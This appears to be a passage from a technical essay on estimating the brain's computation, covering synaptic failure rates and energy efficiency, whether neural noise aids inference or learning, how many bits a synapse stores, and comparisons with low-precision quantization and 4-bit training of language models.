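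William Levy and Robert Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, argued that synaptic failures make sense when the receiving neuron is taken into account. A neuron with 10,000 reliable synapses could receive up to 320,000 bits a second if its inputs were independent and fired at 4 Hz. If it also fires at 4 Hz, its own axon can carry at most 32 bits a second. Most of the incoming information can't reach the output, so the neuron would save energy by losing some of it before spending energy on synaptic currents.

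The binomial model shows how many failures the neuron can afford. Suppose n independent inputs have equal weights and one release site each. The total number of vesicles released in a bin has a variance of nsp(1 − sp), of which nsp(1 − p) comes from random failures. If both follow bell curves, the total carries

½ log₂[(1 − sp)/(1 − p)]

bits about the number of arriving spikes. The number of inputs cancels out. When spikes are rare, this is close to ½ log₂(1/f), where f = 1 − p is the failure rate. Setting it equal to H(s), the most information the output axon can carry, gives Levy and Baxter's result:

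f ≈ 4^(−H(s))

At 4 Hz the formula gives a failure rate of 89 per cent, or a release probability of about 0.11. At 20 Hz it gives a failure rate of 67 per cent. Both are close to the rates inferred for living brains, even though none of the formula's parameters were fitted to synapses. However, the match depends on the firing rate. At the 0.16 Hz that Lennie calculated for human cortex, the formula would give a release probability below 1 per cent, far below the measurements. The bell-curve approximation also breaks down when so few vesicles arrive. Levy and Baxter's argument explains why failures can be economical, but it doesn't reliably predict how many there should be.

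It also measures only how much information a neuron passes on, not whether the information is useful. Schug, Benzing and Steger addressed this in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) by modelling entire networks that had to perform a task. Synaptic failures still improved energy efficiency, and the networks spent most of their energy on a small set of important synapses.

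Reliable release sites can be more energy-efficient when the aim is simply to deliver neurotransmitter. *High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* compared nerve endings on fruit fly muscles. Endings with a release probability of 0.33 released 0.13 glutamate molecules per ATP molecule used, compared with 0.06 for those with a probability of 0.11. In the paper's model, the most efficient probability was about 0.76. An ending uses energy to pump out calcium and sodium after every spike, and that energy is wasted if the ending releases nothing. This is consistent with Levy and Baxter, because a muscle needs the neurotransmitter itself and has no comparable surplus of information to discard.

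### Evidence that synapses trade information for energy

The most direct test, reported by Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, changed the strength of a synapse and measured both the information it transmitted and the energy it used. They studied the connection from the retina to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, in slices of rat brain. They stimulated the incoming fibres with spike trains that retinal cells had produced in response to films of natural scenes. Only 19 per cent of the spikes made the receiving cell fire. Another 55 per cent produced a smaller response, and 26 per cent produced no detectable response. The incoming spikes carried 94 bits of information a second, and the outgoing spikes carried 18.

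Harris and colleagues then used a computer to inject a simulated synaptic current into the cell and varied its size. Larger currents could raise the information transmitted about fourfold. But information per ATP molecule peaked at an average of 0.90 times the natural size, which is statistically indistinguishable from the natural size. At twelve times the natural size, where the cell transmitted the most information, efficiency was less than half its peak. Efficiency peaked exactly at the natural size in six of the ten cells, and far from it in only one.

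This is good evidence about one strong synapse, studied without its usual inputs from the cortex. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (Harris, Engl and colleagues, 2019) examines the next connection along the pathway, where each incoming fibre has only a weak effect on the cortical cell. It reports the same peak in a detailed simulation and in brain slices, with artificial background activity replacing the cell's other inputs. Both experiments support the idea that synapses sacrifice information to save energy. But they varied the response to neurotransmitter, not the release probability, so they don't show that random failures are the best way to do this.

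Malkin and colleagues looked at release more directly by reanalysing five older sets of recordings from the visual cortex and hippocampus. In their model, a synapse uses more energy when its release probability is higher, because it must pump out more calcium, and when it maintains more vesicles. The synapses clustered near the lowest energy the model allows for the mean and variance of their responses. But Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy from those same responses rather than measuring it. Their fitted model also implies that about 15 per cent more energy would halve the variance, which makes it less obvious why synapses remain so noisy.

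An experiment on food-restricted mice shows that the brain can change how much energy it uses for precision. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted male mice's food for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15 per cent less. After a meal, when the mice were no longer hungry, the researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films and moving stripes. Excitatory currents, and the energy needed to reverse them, were 29 per cent lower than in well-fed mice. The neurons fired as often as before because their resting voltage was closer to the threshold and each unit of current had a larger effect. But these changes also let small random fluctuations trigger spikes more easily. The neurons responded to a 32 per cent wider range of stripe angles, and the mice became worse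 at telling similar images apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone from body fat, restored the precision.

These mice saved energy through weaker AMPA receptors. There was no sign that vesicle release had changed, so they did not save energy by letting more spikes fail. The effect may also not apply to all animals, because a follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found that the visual cortex of female mice was resilient to the same kind of restriction.

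### Should an operation count leave out the failures?

An estimate that uses synaptic weights allows for failures, because the weight is the average effect of a spike. If a synapse succeeds on one spike in five and each success raises the voltage by 1 millivolt, its weight is 0.2 millivolts. A program can add 0.2 millivolts each time a spike arrives, which takes one addition per spike however often the synapse fails. To skip the failed spikes, the program would have to add 1 millivolt for one spike in five, and it would need an extra step to select which spikes succeed.

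Choosing at random whether to pass on a spike takes little arithmetic, but more than it saves. Xorshift, a common type of random number generator, needs three bit shifts and three exclusive-or operations for each new number, and the program must then compare the number with p. These seven operations avoid, on average, 0.8 of an addition. A programmer can reduce the number of operations by splitting one long random number into several short ones. Even at ten operations per arriving spike, generating and using the random number would fit easily within the 100 FLOPs that Carlsmith allows at the high end of his range. Simulating a synapse with several release sites needn't take much longer, since one random number and a small table can determine how many vesicles it releases.

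The program could also jump from one successful release to the next. If a spike reaches 10,000 synapses that share a release probability of 0.2, the program can randomly choose how many to skip before each visit and so visit only about 2,000. Calculating each jump usually takes more arithmetic than the four additions it avoids. But on a chip limited by slow memory, the program could still run faster because it fetches only a fifth as many weights.

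A program that simulates a synapse can safely skip the spikes that fail to release a vesicle only if they leave the synapse unchanged, but they often change it. In Mahajan and Nadkarni's model, every arriving spike briefly raises the release probability for the next, whether or not it releases a vesicle. To reproduce this effect, a program would have to update the synapse every time a spike arrives.

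Allowing for failures when counting transmissions also means checking the firing rate, because failed spikes use less energy and a brain with more failures can fire more spikes on the same energy. In Lennie's calculation, raising the failure rate from 20 to 80 per cent doubles the firing rate, so successful transmissions fall only by half, from about 0.10 to 0.05 per synapse per second.

If random failures mainly save energy, they are probably overhead, since a computer can use the synapse's average effect instead. This doesn't settle whether they also help with learning or inference. Nor does the brain's ability to work with most transmissions missing show how many connections a designer could leave out of a network, because a synapse that fails on four spikes in five still contributes on the fifth.

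## Is neural noise useful?

A neuron in the visual cortex might fire five spikes the first time an animal sees a picture and eleven the second time. Random failures at synapses cause some of this variability, but the animal may also have become more alert or moved its eyes. Variability is noise only if it carries no information about anything that matters to the brain. Some neuroscientists think noise helps the brain learn and reason about uncertain things. If they are right, a computer might have to reproduce the noise, and unreliable synapses would not simply be overhead.

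### How much of the variability is noise?

Neurons respond very consistently when an experimenter controls the current that reaches them. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. With a constant current, each neuron fired about the same number of spikes every time, but the timing of the spikes differed increasingly between repeats, reaching a standard deviation of about 31 milliseconds by the end of a 0.9-second pulse. When the current fluctuated as synaptic input does, nearly all the spikes came at almost the same times from one repeat to the next, with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond.

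Much of the difference comes from how fast the voltage rises towards the threshold:

timing error ≈ voltage noise ÷ speed of the rise

With 0.2 millivolts of noise, the timing error is 2 milliseconds if the voltage climbs by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, and 0.2 milliseconds if it climbs ten times as fast. Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the synapses with drugs, so their result covers only the last step, from current to spike.

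Networks in the living brain can amplify small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found that one extra spike in a neuron of the rat's whisker cortex produces about 28 additional spikes in the cells that neuron contacts. If the neuron contacts 1,500 cells, about one in 54 fires an extra spike. Each of those spikes disturbs further cells, so two almost identical states of the network soon lead to different patterns of firing. This sensitivity is called chaos. London and colleagues calculated that it makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on firing rates more than on the exact timing of spikes.

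Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, looked for the source of such noise in a simulated piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference in voltages between the two runs was more than half the difference between unrelated runs. Random transmission at synapses was the main cause and had a much larger effect than noise in ion channels. With all the noise frozen, adding a single spike still made the network's activity diverge, though more slowly.

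Input from the thalamus could partly overcome the chaos in the simulated cortex. Thalamic fibres made up at most 7 per cent of the connections onto cells in layers 4 to 6, but when they were active, a small group of these cells fired at almost exactly the same times in every run. The thalamic spikes were identical in every run, so firing times would probably vary more in a real brain.

Brette (2015) points out in *Philosophy of the Spike* that chaos isn't the same as randomness. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but a sharp fall in air pressure is a good sign of rain. Similarly, similar states of a chaotic network lead to similar spikes for a short time. Brette also describes a case in which variability is a by-product of precise coordination. Suppose two neurons can do the same job and exactly one of them must fire. Tiny differences decide which one does, so a researcher who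 records either cell sees what looks like a coin toss. A model that replaced both cells with independent coin tosses would get the job wrong half the time, because both cells or neither would fire.

Much of the remaining variability may reflect states of the brain that experimenters usually don't measure. Ecker and Tolias (2014) describe a model in which arousal, attention and similar influences multiply a neuron's response by a fluctuating factor, called its gain. If spikes otherwise occur at random moments (a Poisson process), their number varies from trial to trial by

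variance = μ + σ²μ²

where μ is the average number of spikes and σ is the standard deviation of the gain, whose average is 1. With 20 spikes on average and σ = 0.3, the variance is 20 + 36 = 56. Almost two thirds of it comes from the gain, which a researcher could predict by measuring the animal's state.

In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this variability in 25 mice that watched the same 30-second film repeatedly. They recorded about 300 neurons per mouse, along with the animals' movements, pupil size and slower electrical rhythms. The visual cortex switched between three states, each with its own pattern of variability, and stayed in each for about 1.5 seconds on average. While the film played, the main influence on the neurons' firing could change within seconds between the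 film, the animal's behaviour and the brain's internal dynamics. Some of the apparent noise in an average over many showings therefore comes from these changes.

Some cortical neurons show very little noise when the stimulus is well controlled. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice as they felt objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch must still fire a whole number of spikes each time, so its variance is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a Poisson process. The layer 4 cells receive direct input from the thalamus, and cells further from the senses may be less regular.

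### Mistakes without noise

Even large amounts of neural noise may not be the main reason that behaviour varies. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue that in complex tasks most of the variability comes from imperfect inference. They give the example of a politician with a true approval rating of 60 per cent who hires two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. Weighting the results by sample size gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a simple average gets a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the extra variability comes entirely from combining the same data badly.

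Beck and colleagues then simulated a network that locates an object by combining sight and hearing. Adding neurons averaged away the noise that arose independently in each cell (noise that neurons share is harder to remove). But a network that gave too much weight to the less reliable sense stayed inaccurate however large it became. For most interesting problems, the computation needed for the best possible inference grows exponentially with the number of variables, so brains have to approximate.

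Experiments with people support part of this argument. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reported that inference was the main source of variability in people's choices, ahead of noise in the senses and randomness in choosing an action. Inference can be noisy, but the Drugowitsch Lab (2020) describes later work showing that wrong assumptions can also make behaviour variable. If Beck and colleagues are right, a computer that used the brain's approximations on perfectly reliable parts would still make many of the brain's mistakes. The brain would also gain little from less noisy neurons, which may be why noise persists even if it has no use.

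### Noise and thresholds

Researchers have proposed several possible benefits of the noise that does exist. For brain compute estimates, it matters whether each benefit needs noise throughout the network or only a small amount that a designer could control.

The simplest proposal is stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a weak signal cross a threshold. Suppose a detector fires when its input exceeds 1, and the signal has a strength of 0.8 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Without noise, the detector never fires. Adding bell-curve noise gives:

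| Standard deviation of the noise | Fires when signal is present | Fires when signal is absent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 46% | 31% |

A moderate amount of noise makes the detector useful, but a large amount makes it nearly useless again. Noise helps here only because the threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 and removing the noise would make the detector right every time.

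Noise can also help a group of detectors measure the strength of a signal. If 1,000 detectors have the same threshold and independent noise, the fraction that fires rises with the signal's strength. However, 1,000 noiseless detectors with evenly spaced thresholds would measure it more accurately, and a computer can store the strength as a number. Stochastic resonance might help an animal whose neurons can't adjust their thresholds well enough, but it gives a designer no reason to add noise.

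### Sampling from probabilities

Random firing could also let a network represent uncertainty. A glimpse of an animal in the dark might fit several interpretations, and the possibilities soon become too many to list, since even 50 yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ possible sets of answers. A network can instead draw samples, producing likely sets of answers often and unlikely ones rarely.

Lars Buesing and colleagues showed in 2011 how spiking neurons could do this. In their model, each neuron represents one yes-or-no question, and its answer counts as "yes" for a short time after each spike. The neuron's voltage represents the log odds of a "yes", given the current answers of the other neurons:

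u = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

The neuron fires at random but is more likely to fire when u is higher. In the long run, the share of time the network spends in each combination matches its probability. For example, a neuron whose u stays at 1.1 has odds of 3 to 1, so its answer is "yes" 75 per cent of the time.

Sampling takes time to give an accurate answer. After 100 independent samples, the estimate of that 75 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the network produced an independent sample every 20 milliseconds, 100 samples would take two seconds, and halving the error would take eight seconds. Running many copies of the network at once would be faster but would need more neurons.

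This proposal is the best case for widespread noise, because it requires every neuron to fire at random. Even so, each neuron would need only one source of randomness, not one at each of its thousands of synapses. Language models often need far less. The network calculates the probability of every possible next token without randomness, and the program then draws one random number to choose among them. In Kimi K2, that is one random number for about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. This works because there are few enough possible tokens to calculate a probability for each, which isn't true of every problem that a brain might solve by sampling.

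### Noise in learning

Noise can help a learner discover better actions by making it try different ones. A simple rule is to add a random change ξ to a synaptic weight, see whether the reward R is better than the usual reward R̄, and then adjust the weight by

Δw = η(R − R̄)ξ

where η sets the speed of learning. If the random change led to a better result, the rule moves the weight in the same direction. But when many weights change at once, the effect of each is hard to separate from the effects of the others, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Varying 10¹⁴ synapses independently would therefore be a hopeless way to learn. Varying a few neurons that control an action is much more practical.

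Songbirds appear to use a smaller source like this. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced a brain region called LMAN in young zebra finches, and the birds' normally variable practice songs became much more repetitive. A circuit that produces variation during practice is quite different from unavoidable noise at every synapse.

Random failures might also stop a network from memorising accidental details of its training examples. Programmers get this benefit with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. A related method drops individual connections, much as a synapse fails to transmit. For a single unit that adds its weighted inputs, it is possible to calculate exactly what these failures do. If each input xᵢ gets through with probability p, and w̄ᵢ is its average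 weight, the expected squared error in matching a target y is

(y − Σw̄ᵢxᵢ)² + [(1 − p)/p] Σw̄ᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the error without noise. The second penalises large weights, and a programmer can add this penalty directly, without random numbers. In networks with many layers, the penalty only approximates the effect of noise, but programmers can still choose where to add noise, and they normally switch dropout off when training ends. The brain's synapses, however, keep failing even during tasks the animal has known for years.

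Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues (2015), in *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference*, suggest another benefit of random changes to synapses. In their model, these changes keep the network moving among many sets of connections that fit its experience, rather than settling on a single best set. This helps it generalise and compensate for unexpected disturbances. Adding a little noise to each weight update can have a similar effect in artificial networks. Ordinary training already includes some randomness, because each update uses a random selection of the data.

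Synapses might also use noise to signal how uncertain their weights are. In 2021, Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed that each synapse keeps track of a best guess μ for its weight and an uncertainty σ². *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025), which presents a closely related method for artificial networks, writes the biological rule as

Δμ = −(σ²/σδ²)xf − (μ − μ₀)/τ

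Δσ² = −(σ⁴/σδ²)x² − (2/τ)(σ² − σ₀²)

Here x is the activity of the incoming neuron, f is an error signal with variance σδ², and μ₀ and σ₀² are default values to which the synapse drifts back over a time τ. The same error changes a synapse with σ = 0.3 nine times as much as one with σ = 0.1. Each use of the synapse reduces its uncertainty, and a long period without use increases it again.

None of this requires noise, since a program can store σ² as a second number for each weight. Noise comes in with the further proposal that a synapse varies its responses more when its weight is more uncertain, so that the receiving neuron's voltage reflects this uncertainty. If so, synapses with more active inputs should be less variable, and less variable synapses should learn more slowly. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* derives the same predictions from synapses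 that only save energy, so finding these patterns in real synapses wouldn't show that the noise signals uncertainty.

### Learning which synapses should be reliable

Schug and colleagues, whose 2021 model linked synaptic failures to energy savings, tested noise and learning together in an artificial network. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Each of its roughly 200,000 synapses had a strength m and a release probability p, so its average weight was pm. Standard training adjusted the average weight. A second rule adjusted p at each step, raising it by 0.07 if the proposed weight change was large and lowering it by 0.07 if the change was small. Every p started at 0.25 and could not fall below that value.

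Schug and colleagues estimated the network's energy use from its average weights, because in the brain most of the energy for signalling goes into reversing synaptic currents. They then compared it with how much information the network's answers carried about the correct digit. The network that learned its release probabilities was considerably more efficient than one with perfectly reliable synapses. But a network with random failures at a fixed probability, equal to the average that the first network had learned, used more energy than the reliable one. The benefit of noise therefore depended on making the right synapses reliable.

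After training, only a small share of the synapses had high release probabilities. Removing the low-probability synapses first did much less damage than removing synapses at random. This suggests that at least part of the saving came from concentrating the work in a few important synapses, and a programmer can do that without noise by deleting weak connections.

The second experiment tested whether the network could learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Schug and colleagues made synapses learn more slowly when their release probabilities were high, and froze those probabilities once they passed a threshold. In the "split" version, the network learned to tell odd from even for one pair of digits at a time, or did a similar task with pictures of clothing. In the "scrambled" version, each new task rearranged the pixels differently. The table gives the average accuracy over all the tasks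 at the end of training.

| Method | Split digits | Split clothing | Scrambled digits | Scrambled clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Schug and colleagues' method | 82.9% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 75.9% |
| No protection of old synapses | 77.7% | 88.8% | 79.6% | 72.1% |
| Bayesian gradient descent | 80.4% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 78.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.4% | 76.9% | 89.6% | 77.4% |
| Learning all tasks together | 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 87.3% |

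The method reduced forgetting in every case, but two established alternatives did better on the scrambled tasks, and learning all the tasks together worked much better than any of these methods.

To find out what caused the improvement, Schug and colleagues fixed the actual release probability at 0.5 while a hidden value continued to control how fast each synapse learned. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on the split digits and 5.6 on the scrambled ones, so adjusting release probabilities helped. However, both versions had random failures, so the comparison doesn't show that randomness itself improved memory. Testing that would require a network with fully reliable synapses and the same protection of important weights.

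### Free noise

Defenders of useful noise can reply that a brain needs no extra energy to produce it, because molecules move at random anyway. Making synapses more reliable does use energy, though perhaps not much, if the model by Malkin and colleagues is right. Evolution could therefore have used this existing noise for sampling or learning, even where a small separate source would have worked as well. This would explain why a useful process in the brain depends on noise, but it wouldn't be a reason to put noise everywhere in a computer, whose parts are already reliable.

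A program that copied the brain's methods closely might still need random numbers, but generating them takes only a few operations per spike. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, raised the possibility that the brain regulates its noise in complicated ways, which could require more computation. Some regulation is plausible, since small changes in calcium in Nolte and colleagues' simulation altered the balance between excitation and inhibition and sharply changed how reliably neurons fired. The researchers suggest that neuromodulators could adjust this balance to suit the task. If the brain does regulate its noise, a program would have to calculate the right amount as well as produce it. The extra computation would be small if that amount changed over seconds or followed a rule as simple as the one for release probabilities in Schug and colleagues' network. It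 would be large only if the noise at each synapse depended on fast chemistry that no short formula could replace.

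## How precise are synapses?

Random release makes the effect of any one spike unpredictable. But a synaptic weight is the average effect of many spikes, and a synapse could hold that average quite precisely. This precision determines how many bits a computer would need to store each of the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ weights.

### Two synapses with one history

The ideal test of a synapse's precision would be to put it through the same experiences twice and compare its strength afterwards. The nearest natural equivalent is a pair of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so perfectly precise learning should make them equally strong. The difference in their strengths sets an upper limit on the imprecision, because measurement errors and unequal local conditions also contribute to that difference.

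Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for pairs of synapses between the same axon and the same dendrite in electron microscope images of rat hippocampus. They reconstructed a block of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres with 449 synapses and measured the heads of the dendritic spines, the small bulges on which most excitatory synapses sit. Synapses on larger heads are generally stronger. The block contained ten usable pairs, and two other rats supplied seven more. The median coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of a pair's two head volumes divided by their mean, was 0.083. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the spines were no more alike than random pairs.

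The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues let neighbouring sizes overlap enough that an ideal observer would classify a spine correctly 69 per cent of the time. Each size is then larger than the one before by a factor of

1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17

where 1.015 is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that contain 69 per cent of a bell curve. The number of sizes is

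ln 60 ÷ ln 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the CV has a modest effect. Doubling it would leave 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits.

Bartol and colleagues presented 4.7 bits as a minimum, but later estimates are lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block and found a median CV of 0.12 in its ten pairs. They calculated the standard deviation by dividing by N − 1, which for two values gives a result √2 times as large as dividing by N. If the earlier calculation divided by N, this difference alone would raise its median CV from 0.083 to 0.117.

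They then sorted 288 spine heads into bins one CV wide and got 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse's size would carry log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Some are more common than others, so the information is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of spines in bin i. This comes to 4.1 bits. The new method also depends less on extreme cases. Adding a single very large spine from an older data set raises the count from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method jumps from 26 to 39.

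*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports, using another method, 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus and 1.9 to 3.4 bits across a range of mammals. All these figures are based on size, which is an imperfect proxy for strength. Bartol and colleagues note that earlier measurements of release probability at paired contacts in the neocortex implied about ten times as much variability as they found in spine volume.

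### Two states or many?

Data from the mouse visual cortex suggest that much of the variation in synapse size may not come from a shared history. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses connected the same two cells, often on different branches and typically 46 micrometres apart.

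A model with two overlapping groups, small and large, fitted spine sizes better than a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Typical large spines had about four times the volume of typical small ones, and sizes varied considerably within each group. In the fitted model, both synapses were small in 49 per cent of pairs, both were large in 33 per cent, and one was small and the other large in 18 per cent. After accounting for group, the size of one synapse in a pair barely predicted the size of the other.

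These percentages imply that knowing one synapse's group gives about 0.3 bits of information about its partner's. A two-state variable can hold at most 1 bit, so the part of the size that clearly reflects shared history holds between 0.3 and 1 bit, far less than 4.7. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that most of the graded variation comes from spontaneous fluctuations, which continue even when drugs block neural activity. The variation could also reflect signals confined to one stretch of dendrite, which would help to reconcile the results because the hippocampal pairs were within a few micrometres of each other.

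The evidence for two separate peaks is weak (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappear when the sample includes synapses from axons of unknown cell type. Mixing cell types could hide the peaks, but they may also be specific to this one kind of connection.

### Storing, transmitting and learning

A synapse that stores its weight to within 10 per cent can still transmit individual spikes very imprecisely. With one release site and a release probability p of 0.1, the response to a spike has a CV of 300 per cent. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average to set its size as precisely as they observed:

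n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × CV²) ≈ 1,300

A neuron firing at 1 Hz takes 22 minutes to produce 1,300 spikes. At the 0.16 Hz that Lennie calculated for human cortex, it takes more than two hours. Some of the chemical reactions that adjust synapses integrate signals over minutes to hours, so they could integrate over this many spikes.

Rounding a weight to one of 24 sizes therefore adds very little error to a single transmission. But the rounding error is the same every time, so averaging over more spikes through that synapse doesn't remove it. It becomes harmless only if the errors at different synapses mostly cancel.

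Neither the number of bins nor the entropy measures how much useful information a synapse has learned. Synapses with random sizes would also fill 24 bins and have a high entropy, but they would have learned nothing. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that even when the sizes do reflect experience, the network has to retrieve the information through spikes. It recovers less this way than an observer who could inspect every synapse directly. In the memory network that David Willshaw and colleagues described in 1969, each synapse is either on or off, and the network can retrieve at most ln 2 (about 0.69) bits per synapse.

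Giving synapses more possible weights doesn't necessarily let them store more. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses with a few discrete weights can store about as much as continuous ones if the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value, which is comparable to the number in real brains.

### How coarse can artificial weights be?

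Engineers can directly test how much precision a network needs by rounding its weights, which is called quantization, and measuring how much worse it performs. In a common 4-bit format, FP4, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each small block of weights shares a scale factor, which the chip multiplies back in. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.047 is divided by 0.02 to get 2.35 and rounded to 2, so the network uses 0.040. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight.

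The 4 bits of an FP4 number are not directly comparable to the 4 or 5 bits of a synapse. One of the FP4 bits holds the sign, which a synapse from an excitatory neuron can't change. That leaves only seven sizes other than zero, compared with the 24 to 26 that the researchers counted for spines. The two figures also come from different sources, since a designer chooses the number of bits in a format, while the figure for spines is based on how much matched pairs differ.

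Early results disagreed about how far quantization could go. In 2024, a design called BitNet b1.58 restricted each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if all three are equally common. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that training in low precision acts like reducing the number of parameters. They also found that rounding after training does more damage to models trained on more data. Their best trade-off was around 6 bits. *QuEST* (2025) lowered that to about 4 bits with a better training method.

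Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, went lower still by asking how best to use a fixed amount of memory. They fitted the formula

effective parameters = N(1 − e^(−P/3.32))

where N is the number of weights and P is the average bits per weight, including scale factors. A weight with 4.25 bits is worth 72 per cent of a full-precision weight, and one with 1.25 bits is worth 31 per cent. For the same memory, a designer can therefore get more effective parameters from many coarse weights than from a few fine ones. Maskey and colleagues tested this with three models that each needed about 7.8 gigabytes for their weights. The last row of the table assumes two FLOPs per weight.

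| | 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 12 billion weights, 4-bit | 31 billion weights, 1-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |
| FLOPs per token | 8 billion | 24 billion | 62 billion |

The 1-bit model did best on most of the tests, but it needed almost eight times as much arithmetic per token as the 16-bit model. All three were small and trained on only 150 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

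Four-bit weights are now common in released models. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model use them for the experts, the selectable blocks that hold most of the weights. All three keep other parts at higher precision. A network's signals may also need more bits than its weights. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit signals, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026).

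### Training in 4 bits

Companies have also begun to train models with mostly 4-bit multiplications. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent on a hard knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), against 62.62 per cent for the 8-bit model, but was about three points worse at programming. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a much larger run, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on smaller models. The table shows how much 4-bit training raised the loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token.

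| Model | Tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1%, then just over 1.5% near the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |

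The last figure is less direct than the others. Instead of training a second 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens.

A small rise in loss may have little practical effect. When NVIDIA switched a related model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), to 8 bits late in training, its loss fell but its task scores did not improve. However, all of these runs kept about 15 per cent of the network, mostly the final layers, in a higher-precision format than 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues quantized every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

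### How much does each parameter memorise?

In both synapses and artificial networks, the number of bits in a weight sets only an upper limit on how much learned information it holds. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this information in language models by training them on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the models were given more data, the total they memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can memorise about 450 megabytes, while its weights take up 2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

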